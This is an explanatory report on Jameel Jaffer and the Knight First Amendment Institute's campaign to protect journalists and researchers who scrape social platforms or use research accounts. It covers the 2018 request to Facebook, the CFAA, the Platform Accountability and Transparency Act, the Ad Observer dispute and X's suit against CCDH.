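# Jameel Jaffer's campaign for independent research on technology platforms

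## The 2018 request that Facebook permit independent investigations

Jameel Jaffer is a lawyer and the first executive director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates, does research and educates the public on freedom of speech and of the press. Columbia and the Knight Foundation established the institute in 2016 with an endowment of $60 million, according to Columbia University's *Knight Institute at Columbia Works to Protect Free Speech* (2017). Jaffer came from the American Civil Liberties Union, where he led or co-led the teams that forced the Bush administration to release its "torture memos" and the Obama administration to release its "drone memos", according to the institute's biography, *Jameel Jaffer*. In 2018, he and his colleagues began a campaign for access to knowledge that companies control, starting with a letter to Facebook. They argue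 that journalists and researchers should be able to investigate large platforms, meaning online services such as Facebook or YouTube through which users interact, without the companies' permission and without fear of being sued or prosecuted.

### Why a researcher needed permission

Facebook shows each user something different, so an outsider who wants to know how the site treats people has to collect many observations or view the site as different users would. Investigators can collect observations by scraping, which means using software to gather information from a website automatically. They can also create research accounts, which exist only to test how a platform responds to a given kind of user. TheirTube, a project that Mozilla funded, runs six research accounts to show how YouTube's recommendations change with a viewer's apparent politics.

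In 2018 Facebook's terms of service, which every user has to accept, banned both techniques. The terms prohibit collecting data "using automated means (without our prior permission)", so investigators had to ask Facebook for permission. Its requirement that people use their real names ruled out accounts for invented users. *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, a 2022 Knight First Amendment Institute white paper by Alex Abdo, Ramya Krishnan and three co-authors, goes through the terms clause by clause. By then the terms also forbade helping anyone else use these techniques, and Facebook claimed that the bans applied to people who had already left the site.

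Facebook could close the account of anyone who broke its terms, which might end a researcher's project, and could sue that person for breach of contract. It could also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law that imposes civil and criminal liability for unauthorized access to computers.

The CFAA is an anti-hacking law, but its vague wording also made it a threat to reporters. Congress passed it in 1986, after President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into a Pentagon computer, and asked his advisers whether that could happen. The law made it an offense to access a computer "without authorization" but did not properly define the phrase. Facebook, federal prosecutors and some courts had read it to cover visitors who break a website's terms, on the argument that the owner authorizes visits only under those terms. Prosecutors used this reading against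 Lori Drew, who had set up a fake MySpace account to bully a teenage girl who then killed herself. A jury convicted Drew, but a judge later threw out the conviction because what she had done was not hacking.

Kashmir Hill and Surya Mattu, reporters at the technology site Gizmodo, came up against Facebook's terms of service in their reporting. Hill was investigating "People You May Know", the feature through which Facebook suggests new friends, which had suggested a relative she did not know she had. In Gizmodo's *How Facebook Schemed Against Its Users*, she described a sex worker, under the pseudonym Leila, who gave clients a false name, a separate email address and a burner phone number, none of which she had given to Facebook. Facebook still suggested her clients as friends on her real-name account. Hill and Mattu built a program, the PYMK Inspector, that logged every suggestion a user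 received. By November 2017 they had worked out most of how the feature made its suggestions. It drew on a vast store of contact details, including ones that the person concerned had never entered.

In January 2018, after an outside security review, the two reporters released the tool so that anyone could study their own suggestions. A Facebook spokesperson contacted them the next day. According to their account in Gizmodo, the company first objected that the program asked users for their passwords, which could train people to fall for phishing. It wanted the tool taken down and the data deleted, but the reporters had no data to delete because everything stayed on users' own computers. They changed the program so that people logged in through Facebook's own page, and Facebook objected again. Allison Hendrix, its head of policy for developers, wrote in February that the company offered no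 official way to collect these suggestions and did not allow automated collection. The security complaint was reasonable, but changing the login did not resolve the dispute, because the ban on automated collection applied however safe the tool was. In March the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, Facebook stopped writing to the reporters, and the tool stayed up.

### The letter and its amendment

On August 6, 2018, Jaffer, Abdo, Krishnan and Carrie DeCell wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of five people. The Knight First Amendment Institute named them in its announcement the next day: Hill; Kate Conger, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*; Cameron Hickey, who had produced stories for the *PBS NewsHour*; Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton; and Aviv Ovadya, formerly of the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility.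 The lawyers asked Facebook to add to its terms a safe harbor, a rule that protects people from legal consequences for an activity if they meet stated conditions. Jaffer said publicly that people need to understand how Facebook's "human and algorithmic decisions" influence public discourse, and that the company should lift the restrictions that stop digital journalists and researchers from finding out.

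The lawyers also argued that applying the CFAA's penalties to this kind of work would violate the First Amendment. But the First Amendment restrains the government, so it gave them much less basis for challenging Facebook's freedom to close an account. That helps explain why they took a draft contract clause to the company.

Nieman Lab's *Facebook roadblocks ProPublica's ad transparency tool* (2019) reproduces a passage in which the lawyers conceded that they knew of no case in which Facebook had taken legal action against a journalist or researcher over its terms. But Facebook had told people to stop several times, and the lawyers argued that this was enough to hinder research. Journalists and researchers had told them of changing their methods to stay within the terms, which harmed their work, and some had dropped projects altogether.

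This claim is hard to check because it concerns work that never happened, and of the people behind it, only Hickey is named. He wanted to find unknown sources of misinformation on Facebook, so he started from known ones, looked at who had "liked" them, and checked what else those people liked. One of them was his grandmother, and her other likes led him to hundreds of pages that nobody had yet identified as junk news. Facebook's API, the official interface through which outside software requests data, would return the content of a page but not the list of pages a user liked. He could click through the lists by hand or scrape them. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Facebook's terms of service obstruct important journalistic research*, he was advised that the legal risk of scraping was prohibitive.

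A lawyer at the Center for Investigative Reporting said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Silicon Valley won't promise to protect journalists. Lawmakers, you're up* (2018) that no journalist had been prosecuted under the CFAA, though some journalists' sources had. The problem came up regularly in the lawyer's own newsroom, but the newsroom had found lawful ways to get the data it needed. This suggests that the law most deters freelancers and small newsrooms with no lawyer to ask.

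The amendment would have permitted the scraping of publicly available data and the use of temporary research accounts, on these conditions:

- The project's purpose is to tell the public something about a matter of public concern.
- The people running it keep the data secure, use it only for that purpose, and do not sell it or pass it on.
- They limit the disclosure of anything that would identify a user.
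- They do not mislead human users. A research account always presents Facebook's software with a made-up person, so the condition has to be about the people on the site.
- The project does not impair the service. Facebook's terms already forbade anything that could "disable, overburden, or impair" its products, and the amendment took over the idea.

Suppose a reporter at a regional newspaper is covering a state legislative election. She writes a program that saves the public posts and comments on all 300 candidates' pages once a day. She also opens two accounts, each identified in its profile as part of the newspaper's research project. One follows only Democratic candidates and the other only Republicans, and she records what Facebook shows each account for a month. Both the scraping and the accounts would have violated the terms Facebook had in place then, starting on the first day.

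Most of the project easily meets the amendment's conditions. How candidates campaign, and what Facebook shows to voters of either party, are matters of public concern. Three hundred pages a day would not burden a company of Facebook's size. The researcher has to store the files securely and refuse any offer from a campaign consultant to buy them. The accounts mislead nobody as long as they follow only public pages. If she used one to join a closed group, the members would be admitting someone they took for a fellow supporter, and the label in the profile, which few of them would read, might not prevent the deception. The label also has a drawback for the research, since it makes the accounts easy for Facebook to recognize and, if the company wished, to treat differently.

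Comments are harder to handle. If a man posts a threat under a candidate's post in his own name, a reporter may want to use it in a story about harassment. Printing his name identifies him, and quoting him without it may also identify him, because readers can search for the sentence. A paraphrase protects him but weakens the evidence. The case for shielding him is fair if he is a private citizen who lost his temper once, but poor if he chairs the county party. Someone has to make that decision however the condition is worded. The Institute's later draft of a federal statute makes consent the test, with an exception for public officials and public figures, but someone still has to decide who counts as a public figure.

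### The objections

The request came five months after the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the profile information of millions of Facebook users, and Facebook was under pressure to let less data out. Mathew Ingram pointed out in Columbia Journalism Review's *Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook's rules?* (2018) that the Institute was asking Facebook to allow practices that had just caused scandals for the company, namely bulk collection of user data and fake accounts of the kind that Russia's Internet Research Agency had used. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, was sharper in January 2019, writing that the press had demanded that Facebook stop outsiders from taking data and was now protesting that it had not meant the press.

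This concern has some merit, since Hickey's project would have gathered the likes of private people, including his grandmother, without asking them. The Institute's answer is to bar investigators from selling the data, passing it on or using it for another purpose. A political consultancy could not have worked within those limits, whereas Hickey wanted the names of pages and did not need to publish who had liked them. Krishnan added that users often learn of privacy risks through journalism and research, and "People You May Know" is an example. A ban on scraping would not have stopped Cambridge Analytica because, as Hill and Mattu noted, its data had left Facebook by what then counted as an official route. The Institute's conditions are weakest on enforcement, because dishonest investigators could break a promise not to pass data on, and Facebook might not hear of a breach until the data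 was long gone.

Ingram also worried about Facebook deciding who qualifies. He thought it might be acceptable for the company to choose which academics qualify, but that a private company ruling on who is a journalist would cause an uproar, and that bad actors could simply claim to be reporters. Jaffer replied in an email to Ingram that the Institute was asking Facebook to judge each project, not to say who is a journalist. The company would consider whether the project's purpose was to inform the public about matters of public concern and whether it protected users' privacy and the platform's integrity. This answers the objection about defining journalists, and it helps with impostors too, because claiming to be a reporter would not qualify a project that failed the test of purpose.

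The request would still let Facebook rule on investigations of itself. Jaffer did not deny that this carried risks, but he told Nieman Lab that Facebook exercising such judgment was "preferable by far" to a categorical ban on the tools. That seems right, since the ban already let the company refuse everyone without giving a reason. Still, he was defending a second-best arrangement, and in the later statute the Institute's lawyers gave the decision to the courts.

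In *Knight Institute's Facebook 'safe harbor' proposal showcases need for comprehensive CFAA reform*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives legal help to journalists, backed the proposal but argued that the CFAA itself needed reform. Breaking any website's terms could violate the CFAA, and amending Facebook's terms would protect people only on Facebook. The Committee compared research accounts with the actors who pose as tenants to catch landlords who discriminate, which it called the most effective way to find violations of the fair housing laws. An investigator who did the same online, with an invented profile, risked a federal claim.

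Courts have since dealt with part of this. Before the letter was written, academics who wanted to test housing and employment websites for discrimination had challenged the CFAA in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge John D. Bates held in 2020 that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a person with access to a computer violates the CFAA by entering parts of it that are off limits, but not merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The Court declined to say whether the limits must be technical or whether a contract can set them. Abdo, Krishnan and their co-authors therefore treat the question as open, since a platform could rewrite "do not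 scrape" as "do not enter if you scrape".

Even a complete reform of the CFAA would leave Facebook able to sue researchers for breach of contract and close their accounts. The requested amendment addressed both risks, but only on Facebook. Because the Committee's remedy covers every website but only the risk of CFAA liability, a researcher in 2018 had reason to want both measures.

### Facebook's answer

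Facebook first replied through Campbell Brown, who ran its partnerships with news organizations. She said that journalists and researchers help to hold the company to account, and that its limits on the use of people's information "sometimes get in the way of this work". She then pointed to tools Facebook already offered: CrowdTangle, which measures how posts perform, and a new API for political advertising. The lawyers had asked for an answer by September 7. Facebook contacted them, and talks began.

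The talks were still going on in January 2019 when Facebook disabled part of a browser extension run by ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. About 16,000 volunteers had installed the extension, which had collected 100,000 ads from their feeds in a year and a half, along with Facebook's explanation of why each person was seeing the ad. Facebook blocked the collection of the explanations. Rob Leathern, a product director there, said that such plugins can expose people's information if misused. ProPublica's president, Richard Tofel, replied that Facebook had cited no evidence of any such problem with the extension. Facebook suggested its own archive of political ads as an alternative, but the archive covered only three countries, left out important targeting data and missed ads that the volunteers had seen. Within six months, there was fairly direct evidence against Brown's claim that other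 channels would be enough.

On June 12, 2019, the Institute published an open letter in which more than 200 researchers made the same claim. They wrote that Facebook says researchers can get what they need through other channels, but that "this is mainly not true". Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who signed the letter, explained in Knight First Amendment Institute's *More than 200 Researchers Support Knight Institute Call to Facilitate Research* (2019) that Facebook is so personalized that many aspects of it cannot be studied rigorously without automated collection, large numbers of participating users or test accounts. According to the 2022 white paper, CrowdTangle showed how many people reacted to a post but not how many had seen it. The paper also reports that Social Science One, a partnership meant to give academics data that Facebook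 had never shared, took almost two years to deliver its first set, and that in 2021 Facebook acknowledged major errors in the data. Researchers who rely only on data the company provides may be unable to detect such errors.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research* (2020) records that Facebook "ultimately rejected" the proposal. According to the white paper, which gives the Institute's side, Facebook said that it could not distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses of the tools.

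Abdo, Krishnan and their co-authors reply that the law draws such distinctions all the time. US health privacy law lets researchers use medical records, mostly with patients' consent and sometimes without it, and European data protection law makes an exception for research. These examples show that a line can be drawn, but they are weaker evidence that Facebook could have drawn it alone, because in both cases a legislature wrote the rule and public authorities enforce it. Facebook would have had to examine projects one by one, at its own expense, and take the blame for any it misjudged, whereas a flat ban brought it some bad press. However, Facebook had examined Hill and Mattu's program closely enough to find a real security flaw, and it still refused after they fixed the flaw.

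Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since expanded the ban to cover automated collection whether or not the collector is logged in to an account, according to the terms reproduced by ConductAtlas. The Institute's lawyers proposed the safe harbor to Congress, which could enact it without Facebook's agreement.

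## The proposed federal law to protect research and open platform data

If Facebook had agreed to amend its terms, it could have changed them back at any time. In January 2022, Abdo, Krishnan, Stephanie Krent, Evan Welber Falcón and Andrew Keane Woods proposed a federal statute instead, in the Knight First Amendment Institute white paper. Woods teaches law at the University of Arizona, and the others worked at the Institute. Jaffer was not an author. Three senators, led by Chris Coons of Delaware, had already copied the proposed text almost word for word into a draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), which they released in December 2021.

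### What the Supreme Court left open

*Van Buren v. United States* concerned a Georgia police sergeant who had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. The Court treated access under the CFAA as a gate that is either up or down. The gate was up for the sergeant because his job gave him access to the database, and his purpose did not matter. Under that test, a researcher who scrapes pages that any user can open seems safe, even if the terms of service forbid scraping.

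In footnote 8, the Court left open whether a contract can be a gate. The white paper points out that even technical barriers are hard to classify. Many sites use CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to stop software, and rate limits, which block anyone who requests pages too fast. Both control how a visitor gets in, but it is unclear whether a court would treat them as gates. It is also unclear what happens when a platform writes to a researcher to withdraw permission to visit, or when someone opens an account under an invented name on a site that anyone may join.

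*Van Buren* also did not address breach of contract. The paper argues that researchers have good arguments against enforcing non-negotiable terms that block work in the public interest. But a court would consider those arguments only after a platform had sued someone, and few academics can afford to defend a test case. A statute could address contract claims, the CFAA and state computer-crime laws together.

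### The draft statute

The draft's main sentence rules out both civil claims and criminal liability for gathering certain information from a platform, provided that the work is part of a journalism or research project that meets the conditions. The protection belongs to the project, so a graduate student, a hobbyist and a national newspaper would all have it on the same terms. The draft was written this way because people without credentials do a great deal of useful research, because "journalist" is hard to define, and because a law that favored a narrow class of journalists might itself conflict with the First Amendment. "Platform" covers any digital service on which users interact publicly, whatever its size.

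The statute would protect three research methods: scraping, research accounts, and data donation, in which users volunteer what a platform shows them, often through a browser extension. The first two were already in the 2018 request. The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, used data donation when it paid Facebook users to browse with software that recorded what they saw. It found that Facebook was still recommending political groups after promising to stop. Data donation was probably added to the draft partly because the Institute was by then representing two New York University researchers in a dispute with Facebook over an extension called Ad Observer.

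Researchers could collect publicly available information, including information that requires logging in to see. Unlike the 2018 text, the draft also lists advertising data, which includes the ads, the advertisers' names, and any explanation the platform gives users for why they are seeing an ad. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, could add other categories if collecting them would not unduly burden privacy.

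The proposal keeps the 2018 request's conditions on purpose, privacy, deception and burden on the service. It adds a condition that bars researchers from giving the data to a government body, helping it with surveillance, or using the data to provide it with any other service.

The FTC would have 180 days to define most of these terms. The stated reason is that platforms differ and keep changing, so an agency can define "publicly available" better than Congress can. That is sensible, but researchers would not know exactly what the law protected until the agency had finished, and a later commission could narrow the definitions.

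Researchers would first decide for themselves whether a project qualified. If a platform sued, they would have to show a court that the project did. This would take the final decision away from the company, but a freelancer who received a threatening letter would still have to find a lawyer. According to the proposal, platforms would probably challenge some projects informally, and some researchers would probably defend their work to the company to avoid a lawsuit.

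The statute would not require platforms to remove technical barriers or stop them from building new ones. It would protect researchers who got around a barrier while meeting the other conditions, and the authors think many could, because researchers collect far less data than commercial scrapers do. The statute also would not stop a platform from closing a researcher's account. This is a serious gap, since a company can close an account in a minute without going to court. When Facebook suspended the New York University researchers' accounts, the researchers also lost access to the data tools it offered to academics.

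### Why protecting outside collection is not enough

A researcher who collects data from outside can see a post and its comments, but only the company knows how many people the platform showed the post to. PATA therefore combines the safe harbor with mandated data access, a legal requirement that platforms share data they hold with researchers or the public. The Knight First Amendment Institute supports both measures on its policy page, *Platform Accountability and Transparency*.

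The white paper cites gaps in Facebook's voluntary disclosures as evidence for a legal duty. The Ad Library, the company's archive of political ads, still lacked targeting data, and researchers could not use it to search ads on other subjects, which swindlers and propagandists can also use. Facebook claimed that its collection of political ads was comprehensive, but the New York University team found that tens of thousands were missing. The company did release some targeting data, but only for ads that ran between August 3 and November 3, 2020, so researchers could not use it to study the weeks before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

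The history of CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for measuring reactions to posts, is more damaging. Journalists used it for stories that embarrassed the company, and Nick Clegg, one of its top executives, complained that the company's own tools were helping them to "consolidate the wrong narrative". Other executives considered adding figures that would give a fuller picture, but dropped the idea when they learned that false and misleading news would still look extremely popular. Facebook then broke up the team that had developed the tool. This account, which comes from the *New York Times*, is the best reason to want a legal duty, because it suggests that the company's openness depended on what people found. Social Science One, the academic partnership, lost several funders while it waited for data, and the data that arrived was far more limited than Facebook had promised.

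A legal duty to disclose data would not guarantee that the data was correct, though, so the authors want the safe harbor even if Congress passes a disclosure law. Researchers had to redo the analysis for several papers because of errors in the Social Science One data. Someone outside the company has to be able to collect a sample and compare it with the official figures.

### PATA in the Senate

Coons formally introduced the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (S. 5339) in the U.S. Senate on December 21, 2022, with Rob Portman, Amy Klobuchar and Bill Cassidy. Under the bill, a researcher at an American university or nonprofit would apply to the National Science Foundation for access to platform data. The foundation would judge the project's merit and decide what data the project needed, and the FTC would set safeguards, which might include encryption or a log of the researcher's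 keystrokes. The platform could object that it did not have the data, that releasing it would create serious security or privacy weaknesses, or that the safeguards were inadequate. Otherwise it would have to hand the data over. The bill excludes private messages, biometric data and precise locations.

Before publishing, the researcher would have to let the FTC check the analysis for personal information and trade secrets. An academic might accept this to get data available nowhere else. A reporter at a commercial newspaper could not apply, and few reporters would want a government agency to read their work before publication. For reporters, the useful parts of PATA are the safe harbor and the information platforms would have to make public.

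The publishing duties address several of the failures the white paper describes. Platforms would have to keep a public archive of every kind of ad, showing who paid for each ad, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. They would have to publish widely seen posts, including at least those with 10,000 or more viewers, with figures for both views and reactions. They would also have to report twice a year on how their ranking algorithms work and what the algorithms are designed to maximize.

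The senators kept the structure of the Institute's safe harbor in S. 5339 but changed some of its terms. In 2025 Coons drafted a heavily rewritten version as an amendment to S. 1829, a bill against the sexual exploitation of children.

| | Institute's draft (January 2022) | S. 5339 (December 2022) | Coons's amendment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any on which users interact publicly | Those with at least 50 million monthly US users | Any that is mainly a forum for users' content |
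| Legal protection | Against all civil claims and criminal liability | The same | Against claims by the platform; protected collection alone is not unauthorized access |
| Data donation | Protected | Protected with the user's explicit consent | No separate category, but automated collection includes browser extensions |
| Government | Researchers may not supply it with data | No such bar | It may not compel researchers to hand over data for an investigation of an individual |
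| Rules | FTC, within 180 days | FTC, within a year | Secretary of Commerce, within 180 days |

The size threshold in S. 5339 makes sense for the disclosure duties, which are expensive to meet, but much less sense for the safe harbor, which would only require a small company not to sue. Under the 2022 bill, someone who scraped a small forum where extremists gather would have had no protection.

Dropping the ban on giving data to the government would arguably not protect researchers who volunteered it to the police, because S. 5339 lets them use what they collect only to inform the public. Subpoenas are a harder case. The Institute's draft does not address them, and a court that read the ban literally might withdraw protection from a researcher who had obeyed a court order. Coons's amendment handles subpoenas better because it restrains the government.

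The amendment also relies less on regulators. It defines public information in the statute and bars the Commerce Department from defining "journalism" further or specifying what counts as a matter of public concern. A hostile administration could otherwise use those definitions to exclude research it disliked.

When Coons reintroduced PATA in June 2023, the enforcement section changed more than the safe harbor. The new text dropped the 2022 bill's civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, though the FTC could still treat a refusal to share data as an unfair or deceptive practice. John Perrino of the Stanford Internet Observatory described the bill's changes as minor in *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* (2023), which is accurate for the safe harbor, where the bill mostly replaced the word "data" with "information".

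Coons and Cassidy introduced the current version, S. 3292, on December 1, 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025). It keeps the application process and the publishing duties, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons's *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). The safe harbor appears to follow Coons's amendment. PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, describes protection from lawsuits by platforms, with exclusions for genetic data and nonconsensual intimate images that are in the amendment but not in the 2022 bill.

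Nadine Farid Johnson, the Institute's policy director, called the new bill "a vital step in the right direction". Six senators put their names to the 2023 announcement, but S. 3292 has only three sponsors: Coons, Cassidy and, since January 2026, David McCormick. In September 2026 the bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the tracking site PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

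### Privacy

A federal law would make it easier for researchers to collect people's posts, and most of those people will never have agreed to it. The white paper accepts that platforms have good reasons to ban scraping in general. It gives another example of research that served users' privacy: academics at Princeton and Northeastern discovered that Facebook targeted users with ads based on phone numbers they had supplied only to secure their accounts.

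The privacy risk that the safe harbor adds depends on the kind of information collected. A candidate's public posts are hardly private, but a browser extension that records a volunteer's whole feed will also collect posts that friends meant only for their friends. The volunteer can consent to sharing her own data but not theirs. The Institute's draft largely leaves this problem to the FTC. Under Coons's amendment, a post restricted to a specific audience is not public information, so a careful researcher would have to filter it out.

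The amendment also gives more protection to users whose posts are quoted. The Institute's draft restricts publishing anything that would "readily identify" a user. The amendment adds "alone or in combination with other information", which seems to cover an anonymous comment that readers can trace by searching for its words. Under the amendment, only adults can consent to being identified.

Coons's amendment is also fairer to the people whose data is collected. The Institute's draft bars "civil claims" without saying whose, so it might block suits by those users as well as by platforms. The amendment bars only the platform's claims, so a researcher who carelessly collected private posts could still face a claim from the people who wrote them, if another law gave them one.

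Enforcement is still the weak point, as it was in 2018. Researchers who misuse data lose the safe harbor only if someone finds out. PATA's application process, which covers the more sensitive data, is much stricter, with access logs and possible criminal liability. It seems reasonable to control data that only the company holds more tightly than data anyone can already see.

### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

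The disclosure duties, unlike the safe harbor, require platforms to speak, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. The Supreme Court strengthened the companies' position in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it said that the First Amendment protects platforms' decisions about which posts to display and in what order. If ranking posts is like editing a newspaper, requiring a platform to explain its ranking is something like requiring editors to explain their choices to the government.

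The Institute accepts the premise. In *Written Testimony of Nadine Farid Johnson*, Farid Johnson (2026) told the Senate Commerce Committee in March that courts had been right to protect content moderation. She still asked Congress to require transparency, which she said it could do within the limits of the First Amendment. But she did not explain how to tell which disclosure rules are permissible, and PATA imposes very different kinds of duties. Reporting who paid for an ad and how many people saw it is factual. Statistics on posts that break a platform's rules, sorted by rule, are closer to what California required in a law on hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court found in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that the law's reporting requirements were probably unconstitutional. The ad archive therefore seems fairly likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, and the moderation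 reports much less likely. The 2022 bill provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so the safe harbor would remain even if the moderation reports were struck down.

Farid Johnson was testifying about Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. She opposed repeal, arguing that without it platforms would take down true accusations against powerful people because they could not tell which were true. She said that if Congress amended the provision, it should make the protection conditional on platforms being transparent, protecting privacy, and letting users take their data and contacts to a competitor.

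S. 5339 contained a much milder version of this. A platform that refused to provide data would have lost its immunity only where the refusal was "a direct and substantial contributor" to the harm in the lawsuit. Hardly any plaintiff could have shown that, because it is hard to see how withholding data from a researcher injures a particular user. The 2023 text has no such section where the 2022 bill had put it, between the enforcement rules and the safe harbor. Farid Johnson's condition would give companies a much stronger reason to comply, but it would not avoid the constitutional question, because the government generally cannot require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. She said that enacting the duties directly would help more people, because they would also bind companies that do not rely on Section 230.

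The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to share data with vetted researchers and to let qualifying researchers access public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly because X's terms of service barred qualifying researchers from scraping its public data. In the United States, X can put the same ban in its terms and sue researchers who break it.

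## Researchers shut out, sued and threatened with deportation

X has sued over platform research, and Facebook has shut researchers out without going to court. Since 2025, the US government has also tried to exclude or deport noncitizens because of their research and advocacy about platforms.

### Ad Observer

Laura Edelson, a doctoral candidate in computer science at New York University, and Damon McCoy, a professor there, built the browser extension Ad Observer with several colleagues. When volunteers who had installed it used Facebook, the extension copied the political ads in their feeds, along with details of how the advertisers had targeted them, and sent this data to the researchers anonymously. The team published the results on a website, Ad Observatory, which local reporters from Wisconsin to Florida used to write about campaign advertising in their states.

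The team could also check Facebook's Ad Library against the copies. In October 2020 the Consumer Federation of America (2020) and dozens of other groups wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the project had helped expose serious flaws in the library, including missing political ads and confusing, contradictory spending figures. The signatories supported the project and credited it with some discoveries that newsrooms had published, but these two findings came from the team's own audits.

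They were writing because Facebook had sent Edelson and McCoy a cease-and-desist letter on October 16, less than three weeks before the presidential election. The company demanded that the two researchers stop using the extension and delete the data they had collected, and threatened further action if they had not complied by November 30, after the election.

Facebook said browser extensions could violate its users' privacy, which is a fair concern about extensions that record a whole feed. The signatories replied that Ad Observer collected only ads, and linked to its published code so anyone could check.

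After months of talks, Facebook suspended the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and a lead engineer on August 3, 2021. Hours earlier, Edelson had told the company that she and McCoy were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The timing suggests that the new study prompted the suspensions but does not prove it, because Facebook had been threatening the project for more than nine months. Edelson said the suspensions also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through her team.

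Facebook also argued that it had to stop the project under a consent decree, a settlement with the FTC that required it to protect users' data. Two days after the suspensions, Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Zuckerberg that the decree did not require this. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the two researchers, Levine also rebuked Facebook for invoking the decree in public and for failing to warn the FTC of its plans. He expressed support for research into "opaque business practices, especially around surveillance-based advertising".

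McCoy added that the "users" whose privacy Facebook claimed to be defending were advertisers, who had agreed to make their ads public. He and Levine rebutted most of the company's case. But Levine had told Facebook only that it was free to leave the accounts open, and its terms of service still let it close them.

The Institute said in 2020 and 2021 that the safe harbor it requested in 2018 would have permitted Ad Observer. This is only partly convincing. The proposed amendment covered scraping publicly available data and using research accounts. The volunteers were using their own accounts, so the project would have had to qualify as scraping public data. The ads themselves probably would qualify, since advertisers pay to show them to strangers and Facebook publishes the political ones in its own archive.

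The 2018 amendment would less clearly have covered the targeting information. Facebook shows its explanation of why a person is seeing an ad only to that person, and the explanation may reveal something about them, such as their age or interests. A volunteer can choose to share it, but that does not make it publicly available. Facebook could therefore have accepted the amendment and still objected to the collection of targeting information, which was the most valuable part of the project because the Ad Library lacked it.

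The 2022 draft statute fits Ad Observer much better because it explicitly covers both data donation and the explanations that accompany ads. It would probably have protected Edelson and McCoy from the legal action that Facebook's letter implied, but it would not have stopped Facebook from closing their accounts ten months later. The 2018 amendment, if it covered the project at all, would have removed Facebook's grounds for closing the accounts because it would have been part of the company's own terms.

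### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that studies hate speech and disinformation and presses platforms and their advertisers to act on its findings. In June 2023, eight months after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X), CCDH published research on the prevalence of hate speech on the platform. X sued CCDH in July. According to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), X accused CCDH of collecting information in breach of contract as part of a campaign to "censor a wide range of viewpoints".

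X said that CCDH had scraped posts in violation of X's terms and had used a borrowed login to reach data held by Brandwatch, a company that analyzes social media for paying clients. X brought a contract claim over the scraping and a CFAA claim over the login. It sought compensation for the advertising it had lost.

A federal court in California dismissed the suit in March 2024. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," the judge wrote. Advertisers had left because of what CCDH published, and the copying of posts had cost X almost nothing by comparison. X had not sued for defamation, as a company seeking damages for a harmful publication ordinarily would, which would have required it to prove that the publication was false. Its CFAA claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technological harm the law covers, such as damage to its computers or data.

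The dismissal was a clear win for CCDH, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Platform Research* called it "a win for free speech." It gives other researchers less protection than that phrase suggests, since the judge did not hold that scraping is lawful or that a platform cannot enforce a ban on it. If X had asked only for an order to stop the scraping, the court could not have dismissed the case so easily as an attack on speech. CCDH also benefited from a California law that lets defendants seek early dismissal of suits aimed at their speech, though the case still took eight months. Not every state has an equally strong law.

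The Institute's draft statute would have blocked X's claim over the scraping if CCDH's project met the draft's conditions. It would probably not have covered the borrowed login, which is not one of the three methods the draft protects.

X appealed the dismissal to the Ninth Circuit. The dismissal apparently still stood in March 2026, when the Institute's lawyers cited it in court without noting a reversal, which they would have had to disclose.

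By then X's description of research as censorship had become common among Republican politicians. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university program that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship. The observatory also faced private lawsuits. It lost its funding and leadership and wound down, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) recounts.

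### The visa and deportation policy

US immigration law allows the Secretary of State to exclude a noncitizen whose entry or activities could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", and to make a noncitizen already living in the country deportable on much the same grounds. In May 2025 Secretary Marco Rubio announced that he would use the exclusion power to deny visas to foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" the censorship of Americans, and to their immediate families.

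The examples of censorship in an internal memorandum were government actions, such as threatening to arrest people for what they do on American platforms, fining the platforms, and detaining their employees. In July, the State Department revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several of his colleagues.

In December the department began to apply the policy to private work. In a cable, it told consular officers to examine the résumés and LinkedIn profiles of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. If an applicant had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or combating misinformation, officers were to seek a finding that the applicant was ineligible.

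When the European Commission fined X on December 5, Rubio called the penalty "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people". Two weeks later he found Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH and a lawful permanent resident of the United States, to be deportable.

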